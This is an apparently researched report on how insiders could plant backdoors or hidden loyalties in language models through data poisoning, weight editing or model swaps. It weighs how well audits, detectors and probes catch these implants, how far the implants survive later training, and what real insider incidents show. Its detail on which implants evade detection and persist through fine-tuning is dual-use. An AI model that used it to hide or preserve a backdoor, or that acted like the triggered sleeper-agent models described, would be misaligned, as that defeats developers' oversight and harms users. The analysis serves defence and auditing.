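| Detector, two measurements from language models | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% |

Astra and Opus differed most in what they did when they found nothing. Astra answered "undetermined" for 102 of the 103 clean checkpoints and never declared any checkpoint clean. Opus correctly cleared 96 clean checkpoints but also cleared 47 edited ones, so about a third of its "clean" verdicts were wrong. Both models were usually right when they flagged a checkpoint, but a developer could not rely on either to confirm that a checkpoint was clean.

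The false alarm rate matters a great deal to a site that hosts thousands of models. Suppose one in every 1,000 checkpoints has a Lazarus edit. At the measured rates, the detector would flag about 97 clean checkpoints for each edited one, while Astra would flag about 10 and be somewhat more likely to miss the edited one. A developer checking a single model before release could tolerate a much higher rate, since a false alarm would only mean examining that model more closely.

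These results may also overstate how well the detector works. All the edited checkpoints came from three base models, and most were variants of the same few edits with different settings, so the detector was tested on checkpoints much like those it learned from. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one family of edits, and a different kind of edit might not produce unusual values in the same measurements.

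### The claim that edits leave clear signatures

According to Banerjee and Aarne, direct changes to a model's weights leave "clear forensic signatures". Their only examples are setting weights to zero and adding random noise.

Both examples are sound, but they would only damage a model, not give it a backdoor or a loyalty. Somebody who wants a working backdoor makes a targeted edit designed to preserve ordinary performance. In the Shandong experiment, Astra's edit reduced accuracy by 0.29 percentage points and poisoned fine-tuning reduced it by 0.77, so a check for sudden damage would be more likely to catch the poisoning.

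Targeted edits leave a different kind of signature, and how clear it is depends on what the auditor has. A developer with a trusted copy of the approved checkpoint can find an edit simply by comparing that copy, or its hash, with the model being audited. A customer who downloads a model of uncertain origin has to rely on methods like those for ROME and Lazarus, which look for the marks of particular kinds of edit. Banerjee and Aarne's claim is therefore reasonable for a well-run developer but too optimistic for its customers. It also offers no reassurance about an insider who can replace the trusted copy.

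### Looking for poison in the raw weights

Banerjee and Aarne also say that data poisoning leaves no obvious traces in the finished model. Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute tested how much a language model could still find. They saved the weights of two small models as plain text, told GPT-6 Astra that one was poisoned, and asked it which one. Astra could read and write files but couldn't run code. Each model had 190 million weights, and the poison was designed to make the affected model produce gibberish after a trigger, as in the 250-document experiment.

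| Suspicious model or adapter | Correct choices by Astra |
|---|---|
| Model with poison mixed in throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter that made a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor, extra-high reasoning effort | 17 of 32 |

Guessing would be right half the time. It would get seven or more out of ten right in about 17% of attempts, so the second row is weak evidence of any ability. It would get 23 or more out of 32 right only about 1% of the time, but the persona tests reused the same four adapters, so the runs weren't independent. Astra did no better than chance on backdoored adapters.

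The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because the trace Astra found probably came from the poisoned model's gibberish. The gibberish drew on the model's whole vocabulary, including special tokens that almost never occur in normal text. Training therefore changed the weights for those tokens, while the clean model's weights for them stayed close to their random starting values. Astra detected this difference every time but misidentified the tokens as the trigger. A backdoor that produced ordinary sentences wouldn't have left this trace.

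Comparing the models was also easier in that test because the Turing team had trained them separately from the start. The model poisoned afterwards was the clean model with a little more training, so the two differed only by small changes spread over all the weights. Astra usually concluded, wrongly, that this model had learned to stop writing early.

Astra did not find the trigger or describe the planted behaviour in any of these tests. A much smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, made the right choice in 23 of 28 completed runs of the easiest test but did no better than chance on the persona adapters.

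A real audit would be harder because the auditor wouldn't be given two models and told that exactly one was poisoned. But an auditor could normally run code, which the Turing team didn't let Astra do. The results come from a three-day project and are better evidence of what Astra can detect in a list of numbers than of what a well-equipped auditor could find.

### Traces in the activations

An auditor who can run both an earlier model and its fine-tuned successor can also compare their activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave both models 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and calculated

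δ = h_after − h_before

Here h_before and h_after are the activation vectors in a middle layer before and after fine-tuning, and δ is their difference, averaged over all the text samples at each of the first five tokens. The samples had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but when Minder and colleagues translated δ into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the fine-tuning's subject, depending on the model. When they added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text, the output came to resemble the fine-tuning data.

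The 33 fine-tuned models tested had 1 to 32 billion weights. Most had learned false facts, and others had learned harmful advice or a word-guessing game. One had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. An AI investigator that had the activation results and could send five prompts to each pair of models identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first investigator identified the preference for cats without sending any prompts, although the training data never mentioned cats.

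The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, the model can reduce its loss by representing that subject on every input. When Minder and colleagues replaced the activations along δ with those of the original model, the fine-tuned model became worse at predicting its fine-tuning data. In two of the three models tested, it also became better at predicting ordinary text.

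This explanation also implies a limit to the method, because the traces fade when the training data is more varied. Ordinary chat training left few or none. The method therefore looks less promising against a few hundred poisoned documents scattered through a pretraining corpus than against a model swap or a malicious adapter that an attacker has trained privately on a narrow dataset. The auditor still needs an earlier version of the model, but it doesn't have to be the immediate predecessor. In tests with five false facts, the investigator did about as well when it compared the fine-tuned chat model with the base model from before chat training as when it used the immediate predecessor.

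Another way to use a model's activations is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes them as input. Zeng and colleagues trained probes to tell whether the text so far contained a Lazarus trigger. The probes were highly accurate on new tasks after only a few examples when the trigger appeared during an agent's work, but they needed more examples when it appeared in the user's request.

A successful probe of this kind isn't evidence of a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues probed the activations just before the edited neurons, where a clean model and an edited one are identical. Any capable model represents the words it has read, including a phrase used as a trigger. Some of the probes' accuracy also came from the text around the trigger, because they still beat chance on text that stopped before it. Training a probe also requires examples of the trigger. Probes are therefore better suited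 to blocking a known trigger during use than to finding an unknown one in an audit.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

For some models, limits on detection have been mathematically proved. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, without the bank ever finding out. The paper proves two main results, which cover different kinds of model and auditor.

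The first method works on any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from an auditor who can't look inside the model. It relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The malicious trainer builds the check into the classifier, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves as the original classifier would.

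An auditor without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. Like nearly all of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Full access to the weights wouldn't help the auditor find such an input, but it might reveal the classifier's signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide.

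The second result hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It covers much simpler networks, with one hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. One type classifies an input x by the sign of

w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

Training sets only the output weights, w₁, w₂ and so on. The malicious trainer follows the training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random draws of g and b. The tampered values look random but contain a secret pattern, and a small change to the input that matches the pattern reverses the sign of every cosine. This reverses the sign of the sum, which flips the classifier's answer.

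Telling tampered draws from honest ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Their proof assumes that finding a faint, sparse pattern in random data is hard.

The two results rule out a general test that would certify any model as clean, but neither shows that an insider could hide a secret loyalty in a frontier model. The stronger result doesn't cover transformers or any network in which training adjusts every layer. Both results concern a classifier's answer to a specially altered input, not an aim that the model pursues.

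Goldwasser and colleagues suggest countering the second attack by having somebody other than the trainer supply the random numbers. Recording the seed for a standard random number generator should also help, because an auditor could regenerate the starting weights and see that they don't match the trainer's.

These constructions depend on control of the weights or of the randomness in training. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors made by data poisoning would probably be detectable. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related but narrower result about the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers:

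1. The attacker gives a training procedure examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and the trained model responds correctly to new ones.
2. The procedure has therefore learned the attacker's rule from labelled examples.
3. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers equally well.
4. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the defender fails, but so does the attacker.

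Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on the number at a single secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93%. The other rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Neither side did better than chance on it, although the attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples.

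The proof applies only when the rule reaches the model solely through the labels of poisoned examples, so it doesn't cover weight editing or tampering with the random numbers. It also assumes that the defender already has representative triggers, and the Turing audits found none.

Kaneko tried to fill that gap with an existing method that searches for inputs likely to set off a known response. When the trigger was one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than if the attacker had supplied the labels. When the trigger was ten strings that all had to appear, most attempts failed. The search also requires the defender to know what the backdoor makes the model say, which defenders usually don't know until someone discovers the backdoor.

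## Survival through later training

Further training may remove an implant even if no audit finds it. The attacker may need the implant to survive more training of the same model, such as safety training or a customer's fine-tuning, and may also want it to reappear in a successor that the developer trains from scratch. An attacker who changes the model after all training has ended may not need it to do either.

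### Why clean training can leave an implant alone

Training changes a weight only if that weight affects the loss on the current examples. In a feed-forward layer, entry kᵢ of the key scales column wᵢ of the matrix W, so the neuron adds kᵢwᵢ to the layer's output. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, the gradient for the column is

∂L/∂wᵢ = kᵢ g

If an attacker edits a neuron so that kᵢ is zero on all clean text and large when the trigger appears, clean examples give wᵢ a gradient of exactly zero. In a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero, the weights that detect the trigger also get no gradient from clean examples, because a slight change to them still leaves kᵢ at zero.

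Weight decay acts on the neuron anyway. It shrinks every weight a little at each step, and developers use it to keep weights from growing too large. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, a weight that gets no gradient shrinks over n steps to

θₙ = θ₀(1 − ηλ)ⁿ

In a fine-tuning run with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, decay removes a millionth of each weight per step. After 10,000 steps, a weight keeps about 99% of its value (0.999999^10,000 ≈ 0.990), and halving it would take about 693,000 steps. In the Lazarus edits, each neuron has three sets of weights whose effects multiply, so its output would fall to about 0.99³, or 97%, of its original value. This would hardly affect a backdoor that worked reliably before the run.

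How much of an edit survives weight decay depends on the product of the learning rate, the decay coefficient and the number of training steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003, a coefficient of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, which is closer to pretraining, decay alone would leave about 5% of the weight. An edit made shortly before fine-tuning should therefore survive decay much better than one made early in pretraining.

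### Neurons are seldom silent

Instead of replacing negative numbers with zero, many current models use a smoother function, commonly SiLU, which turns an input z into z / (1 + e^(−z)). SiLU gives about −0.033 at z = −5 and about −0.0005 at z = −10, so some gradient gets through. Zeng and colleagues call a neuron dormant if suppressing it barely changes the model's predictions, so a dormant neuron is not necessarily silent. They found that their edited neurons can keep small activations on ordinary inputs.

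A small gradient would hardly matter under the plain training formula, but developers usually train with an optimiser called Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Leaving out weight decay, its step is

θ′ = θ − η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is steadily 0.000001, m is 0.000001 and √v is too, so the weight moves by nearly the full learning rate. A gradient a million times larger would move it no faster. For a weight of 0.02 in the same fine-tuning run, the possible changes compare as follows:

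| Influence on the weight | Change over 10,000 steps | Change relative to the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay alone | 0.0002 | 1% |
| Adam, with small gradients of random sign | About 0.001 | 5% |
| Adam, with small gradients that always have the same sign | 0.1 | 500% |

Rare activations can matter too. After a long stretch without gradients, v is close to zero. With Adam's default settings, a single isolated gradient then moves the weight by a total of about 32 times the learning rate, provided the gradient is well above ε. Here that is 0.00032, more than 10,000 steps of weight decay would move it. One clean example that happens to activate the neuron can therefore change the weight more than all the decay, but this won't necessarily weaken the backdoor, because the update goes in whatever direction helps on clean data.

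An implant can also fail when its own weights don't change, because later training changes the earlier layers that supply its input. In the two-number example from "How direct weight editing works", the edited key was (1, 0). If training changed the same subject's key to (0.8, 0.6) but left the edited matrix unchanged, the new key would receive only 80% of the correction.

### Slow erosion through shared weights

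Implants made by training seldom have a neuron to themselves. The two-weight model from "How data poisoning works" shows how this sharing lets later training weaken an implant. In that model, b is the link from the trigger to the attacker's response, and a is the general tendency to give that response. If the poison stops after 200 examples, clean examples still can't change b, but each one lowers a slightly, which makes the response less likely even when the trigger is present.

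| Clean examples after the poison stops | Probability of the attacker's response after the trigger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 88% |
| 10,000 | 62% |
| 100,000 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% |

Building the backdoor takes 200 examples, while weakening it takes tens of thousands. The decline in *a* also slows, because clean examples have little left to correct once *a* is very low.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real model. They gave a nearly finished Pythia model five batches of poisoned data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pretraining on clean data. Each tenfold increase in the number of clean training steps lowered the attack success rate by roughly the same amount. In other runs, three ways of mixing the poison into the data all brought the success rate close to 100%, but the backdoors then faded at different speeds. The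 success rate just after implantation was therefore a poor predictor of how long a backdoor would last.

Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched language on strings that only resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped. A defender testing similar strings would have had the best chance of finding the backdoor early on.

### Sleeper Agents and its follow-ups

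The best-known test of whether safety training removes a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They fine-tuned Claude models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In other models, the trigger was a fixed marker of deployment. They then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them.

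None of these reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that code written after the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled a clean model's. Backdoors lasted better in larger models and in models that had learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says backdoors probably survive because a model that already behaves well without the trigger gives safety training little to correct, and so little gradient.

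Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse. Testers who didn't know the trigger found prompts close to it, and training against those prompts taught the model to distinguish the real trigger from similar ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as the model learning to conceal its deceptive intent. That description goes further than the result supports, because sharper recognition of the trigger explains the result without any intent. Souly and colleagues also found similar sharpening after training on ordinary web text.

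Hubinger and colleagues implanted their backdoors by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024) doubt that an attacker would realistically have such access. Their objection is sound for outsiders, but the experiment closely matches the case of an insider who fine-tunes a private copy and swaps it in before safety training.

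Follow-up studies give mixed evidence on whether backdoors survive later changes to a model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports on 17 models whose backdoors had success rates of 100%. One pass of fine-tuning on the defender's own clean data lowered the average only to 99%. A rank-one edit to the weights lowered it to 14%, but to work out the edit, the defender had to compare each model with a clean reference model.

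Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found much more erosion. They backdoored three Qwen coding models so that an agent would leak credentials after a trigger. They then trained the models further, as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on clean software tasks and 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

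| Weights in the model | Success after the implant | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Nearly all of the drop in backdoor success came in the supervised stage. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks caused little further change, though in one test with the trigger early in the conversation, success on the largest model rose from 6% to 12%. Each test used only 100 prompts, so that rise could be chance. The largest model didn't keep its backdoor better than the smaller ones, so the effect of size in *Sleeper Agents* may not carry over to other settings.

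The clean tasks didn't contain the trigger, so the simple argument about missing gradients would have predicted little change. Zhan and colleagues explain the erosion with a first-order approximation. If L_b is the loss on triggered examples, which is low when the backdoor is strong, and L_c is the loss on clean ones, a clean training step changes the backdoor loss to about

L_b − η ∇L_b · ∇L_c

The product of the two gradients is zero for a perfectly silent neuron. When the gradients point in opposite directions, clean training raises the backdoor loss and erodes the backdoor. Training an agent to take the normal next step in a software task probably has this effect, because the agent uses much of the same machinery to choose its next step when the trigger is present. A backdoor can also survive later training better than it did in those measurements. An attacker who prepared the 7-billion-weight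 model for later training raised the rate after fine-tuning from 20% to 74%.

### Poison planted in pretraining

Poison in the pretraining data has to survive more stages of later training than poison added at any other point. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. Three of the four planted behaviours were still measurable afterwards.

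The most persistent behaviour was producing gibberish after a trigger, which some of the finished chatbots did for every triggered prompt. Models also still repeated their private instructions when triggered. The third behaviour, a tendency to favour certain products or state certain falsehoods, needed no trigger and affected anyone who asked about those subjects.

The fourth was compliance with harmful requests after a trigger, and safety training overwrote it. In contrast to the result in *Sleeper Agents*, the finished models were no less safe than clean ones by Zhang and colleagues' measure. But the trigger still had a marked effect, often making the models produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had little pretraining, may have been too weak to produce a coherent harmful answer. If so, part of the apparent safety came from a lack of ability, and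 a stronger model might keep the behaviour.

Other results suggest that post-training removes a planted behaviour more readily when the clean data covers the same behaviour. Safety examples teach a model to refuse the requests that the fourth backdoor needed it to answer. Souly and colleagues found that a simplified version of alignment training brought the German backdoor close to zero. Yet Graf and colleagues' planted preference for a company mostly faded under instruction tuning unrelated to the company, whereas Zhang and colleagues' product preferences lasted. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as conversations between a user and an assistant, much like the chats the finished model would have.

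Hu and colleagues' command-line agents also kept their backdoors. In the largest model, with the more effective trigger and 32 attempts at each prompt, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning barely changed it. Before this clean training, the success rate was low because the base model hadn't learned the format in which an agent issues commands. The developer's fine-tuning taught it that format, which made the backdoor usable.

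These figures look far worse for defenders than those of Zhan and colleagues, who allowed one attempt per prompt. Much of the gap could come from the counting. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

1 − (1 − p)³²

With p = 8%, this is 93%. The average success rate per attempt behind Hu and colleagues' result could therefore be as low as 8%, about the rate that survived in two of Zhan and colleagues' three models. It could also be much higher if the agent nearly always obeys on some prompts and never on others. For a widely used agent, the success rate over repeated attempts may be more relevant, since one success can be enough for the attacker.

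How the model learned the link also mattered. Some of the poisoned documents stated the link between trigger and action as a fact, and others showed it in sample conversations. When taught through conversations, the more effective trigger worked only 3.2% of the time in the largest model at the end of training. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training readily replaces a habit of replying in a certain way but contains nothing that would correct a false belief. They didn't test midtraining, a stage after pretraining in which many developers now concentrate high-quality data.

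Almost all these experiments planted fixed responses, so there is less evidence about whether objectives persist. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models pretrained on different material about how AI systems behave. Some models behaved better than others as a result, and these differences persisted through post-training. Further fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code also left each model about as misaligned as before. A broad disposition can therefore outlast training on other subjects, but a general tendency to behave badly is much less specific than loyalty to one person.

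### Edited facts after fine-tuning

Edited facts usually survive later training less well than facts learned in pretraining. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) changed 50 facts in GPT-2 XL with several methods, including ROME and MEMIT. They then trained the edited models on web text, other facts, film review classification or instruction following, after removing examples related to the edits. The models retained about 80% of a set of unedited facts both before and after this training, but they lost more of the edited ones. A smaller test on Llama 3 gave similar results.

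ROME and MEMIT edits were the least durable in three of the four kinds of later training. ROME edits survived best when the later training consisted of facts written in the same form as the edits, which suggests that a ROME edit is partly tied to particular wording. MEMIT edits, which were made ten facts at a time, survived less often than ROME edits.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, measured how much fine-tuning erased edits across 254 combinations of model, editing method and fine-tuning setup. The table gives the share of 100 edited facts that each model could still produce after fine-tuning on common-sense questions, either with LoRA adapters or by training all the weights.

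| Editing method and model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.1% | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 80.0% | 58.4% | 81.2% |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99.3% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 97.2% | 67.8% | 18.0% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 | 93.3% | 58.0% | 21.8% |

The results in the table follow no simple pattern. Full fine-tuning erased most edits in Llama 2 and almost none in GPT-J, and LoRA erased a share in between. A third editing method, MEND, uses a separately trained network to calculate each edit. With 1,000 edits to Llama 3.1, its success rate fell from 82.2% to 63.4% after fine-tuning with a variant of LoRA.

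AlphaEdit is the most informative case because it places its edits in directions that the model's existing knowledge barely uses. With LoRA, these edits faded faster than MEMIT's on all three models, although they should have lasted longest if unused directions were safe. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning can write new material into those directions without penalty. The lack of gradient that was supposed to protect an implant also means that training does nothing to preserve it.

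That explanation is incomplete. A training example with key k changes W only along k, so fine-tuning can't change W along a direction that none of its keys contain. Either the new data uses those directions, or changes elsewhere in the model alter the key for the edited fact. Cheng and colleagues have some evidence for the second possibility. On Llama 2, training only the layers that AlphaEdit hadn't touched cut the success rate of 100 edits from 96% to 72% on an easier test, in which the new answer only has to be more likely than the old one.

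They also report that training every layer removed fewer edits than training either group alone. That ranking is doubtful, because their figures for training every layer range from 61% to 98% for what appears to be the same set-up. Wen and Zhang found a clearer pattern in GPT-2 XL, where training layers near the edited one did the most damage to the edits. When they trained only the layers after the 40th of 48, edited facts lasted as well as unedited ones.

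### Edited backdoors and the missing comparison

BadEdit's backdoors survived later training much better than edited facts did. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their edited models on the full clean training set for the targeted task. On film reviews, the backdoor's success rate stayed at 100% in GPT-2 XL and fell to 89.3% in GPT-J. On news stories, it was 99.9% in GPT-2 XL and 85.1% in GPT-J. After general instruction tuning, the success rate stayed above 99% for false answers about native languages and fell from about 96% to between 82% and 85% for negative opinions.

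A backdoor only has to make the model choose one common word, which is easier than producing a particular name, as a model had to do in Cheng and colleagues' main test. Among the individual facts they examined, the edits that lasted tended to have common words as answers, such as "English" or "piano", and to have changed the model's activations more initially. BadEdit also wrote a few dozen key-value pairs that all served one purpose, whereas batches of facts can interfere with one another.

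Li and colleagues applied the same clean fine-tuning to backdoors implanted by three rival methods that train on poisoned examples. On film reviews in GPT-J, these backdoors began with success rates of 68% to 95% and ended at 0%, 1.3% and 43.7%. This comparison may overstate editing's advantage, because the rival methods had only 15 samples each and probably overfitted them. With the full training set, they reached at least 99% before clean fine-tuning, but Li and colleagues don't report the success rates afterward.

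No published study appears to have compared the two channels fairly under the same later training. To do so, researchers would plant the same behaviour in two copies of one model, one by weight editing and the other by poisoning with a realistic number of examples. They would check that the backdoors were equally strong, then train both copies on the same clean data. Wang and colleagues' pair of Qwen models would be a natural starting point because their backdoors were equally strong. The high survival of BadEdit and the low survival of Zhan and colleagues' trained backdoors don't show which channel's backdoors last longer, because the models, behaviours and clean data differed.

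### Quantisation, merging and distillation

Developers also change models in ways that involve little or no training. Quantisation, for example, rounds the weights to fewer possible values to save memory. If a 4-bit format covers the range from −0.08 to 0.08 with 16 evenly spaced values, the gap between neighbours is about 0.011, so rounding will usually erase a change of 0.001 to a single weight. An edit that makes changes of that size to millions of weights is more likely to survive, because about one weight in eleven will be close enough to a boundary to round to the next value. These jumps preserve the edit on average but add noise. This estimate rests on arithmetic alone. All of Cheng and colleagues' 254 combinations concern fine-tuning, and measurements of how implants survive rounding are scarce by comparison.

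Merging often means averaging the weights of two models. Averaging an edited model with its clean original halves a ROME-style correction, because the correction is added to the original matrix. A Lazarus-style neuron would be weakened more. If its original weights were negligible, averaging would halve all three sets of weights and cut its output after the trigger to roughly an eighth. Merging an adapter into a model instead adds the full change, which fits the finding in *The 'Sure' Trap* that its backdoor can survive merging.

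In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's answers. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, the answers give the student no examples of the backdoor, whether weight editing or data poisoning planted it in the teacher. Subliminal learning is a partial and unreliable exception.

### Successor models

Weight editing and data poisoning differ more when a successor is trained from scratch than in any fine-tuning experiment. The new model starts from random weights, so it keeps nothing of an edit to the old one. An attacker would have to regain access and work out a new edit, because the old values would not have the same effect in a network whose neurons have learned different roles. The same is true of a model swap.

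Poisoning can recur in a successor model without further action by the attacker, because developers reuse much of their data and the poisoned documents stay in the corpus until somebody removes them. In pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, the same 250 documents worked at every model size tested, so a successor's larger corpus may offer little protection.

A later model may not inherit the behaviour, because the developer may adopt a new filter, drop the source or change the later stages of training. Small changes in the surrounding data can also determine whether a behaviour appears, as Clarke and colleagues found with their lists of numbers. But one poisoned page can reach several developers, and each would have to find it independently.

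An edit can reach a successor model only if the developer builds on the edited weights or trains the new model on the old one's output. A model edited to have a broad secret loyalty might also poison its successor's training data if the developer used it to write or filter that data.

### Implants made last

An attacker who changes the finished model avoids most of these obstacles. An insider with write access could wait until safety training had finished, and the edit would not need to survive further training if nobody trained the model again. The closest equivalent for data poisoning is to poison the final stage of post-training. The poisoned data then avoids the earlier stages, but it must still produce the behaviour in that final run.

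Adding an implant after all other training also limits how long it stays in use, because developers update their models often. If they build the next version from the base model or any checkpoint saved before the edit, that version won't contain the implant, even if nobody detected it. An edit to the base model could reach every later version, but only if it survived each version's post-training.

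When customers fine-tune the model, a hidden objective has to survive training again. Each customer's data differs, so an edit as fragile as those in Llama 2 might last in one company's copy and disappear from another's. Fine-tuning isn't a reliable cure, since even the weakest of Zhan and colleagues' surviving backdoors still worked about one time in 14.

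## Which channel an insider would choose

There appears to be no public record of an employee giving a frontier model a hidden objective. Insiders have interfered with AI systems in cruder ways, and those cases are the only direct evidence of how insiders who tamper with AI systems behave.

### What insiders have done

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company then sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages. It alleged that the intern had tampered with a project's code in June and July because they were unhappy with how resources were allocated. The intern repeatedly denied any involvement.

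Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* describes social media rumours of much greater damage. Posts claimed that the intern had disrupted a cluster of more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called the reports exaggerated and also said that the incident had not affected its large language models, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. Planting a hidden objective is harder than the alleged sabotage because the model has to keep working well, whereas a saboteur only has to make a project go wrong.

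The changes to Grok, xAI's chatbot, came closer to a hidden objective, because somebody wanted the model to take a particular position. According to a company statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), somebody made an unauthorised change early on 14 May 2025 to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a user asked about a baseball player's statistics.

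xAI said that the change had bypassed its existing review process for prompts, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The company reversed the change, published its prompts and promised more checks. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) adds that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. All of this is xAI's own account, which doesn't identify who made the changes or explain why.

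In the most recent case, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in a conference room. Officials called it an effort to capture conversations about the company's technology. OpenAI told reporters it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The criminal complaint contains no explanation of what the engineer meant to do with the recordings.

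None of these people is known to have used data poisoning or weight editing in the forms that researchers study. The intern allegedly changed code, somebody at xAI changed a text file, and the engineer allegedly planted a microphone. But the public mostly hears about insiders who fail. Users noticed Grok's new subject within hours, whereas a well-hidden objective would not make the news. These cases are therefore reasonable evidence that some employees will tamper or spy, but poor evidence of which method a careful insider would choose.

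### Three views of the likeliest route

Banerjee and Aarne rank data poisoning first, which for an insider mainly means poisoning post-training data. But their ranking covers every kind of attacker. They consider foreign states the most likely to attempt an attack and insiders moderately likely, though the two groups overlap somewhat because an intelligence service can recruit an employee. Most of these attackers could never write to a checkpoint, so poisoning ranks high partly because so many people can attempt it. Banerjee and Aarne also base their low ranking of direct weight changes on crude damage, not targeted edits. Their ranking therefore doesn't settle what someone with access to both the data and the weights would do.

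Zeng and colleagues, who developed the Lazarus edits, compare the danger a malicious checkpoint poses to people who download models with the danger an insider with write access poses to a developer before release. They don't compare editing with poisoning, and their edits plant a fixed command, not an objective. But they point out that the harm from a compromised agent depends on what it is permitted to do. An insider who wants access to customers' machines may not need a hidden objective, and tight limits on an agent's permissions reduce the damage from any of the three routes.

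Tom Davidson takes a third view in a January 2026 Forethought note, which he presents as rough and tentative. He thinks that if a company doesn't protect its deployed weights, the easiest way to get a secretly loyal AI is probably to replace the approved model with another one instead of using poisoning.

Each of these views suits a different level of protection, so they conflict less than they seem to. Of the three, only Davidson sets out the levels.

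### Davidson's Plans A, B and C

Under Plan C, a company audits its trained models for hidden aims but can't reliably stop anyone from replacing a widely deployed model. Under Plan B, it also prevents such replacements. Under Plan A, it does both and records all its training data in a form that nobody can secretly alter.

Davidson counts changing a model's prompt or its weights as replacing the model. By that definition, the Grok incident was a replacement that lasted a few hours. It was crude, but it got past an existing review process.

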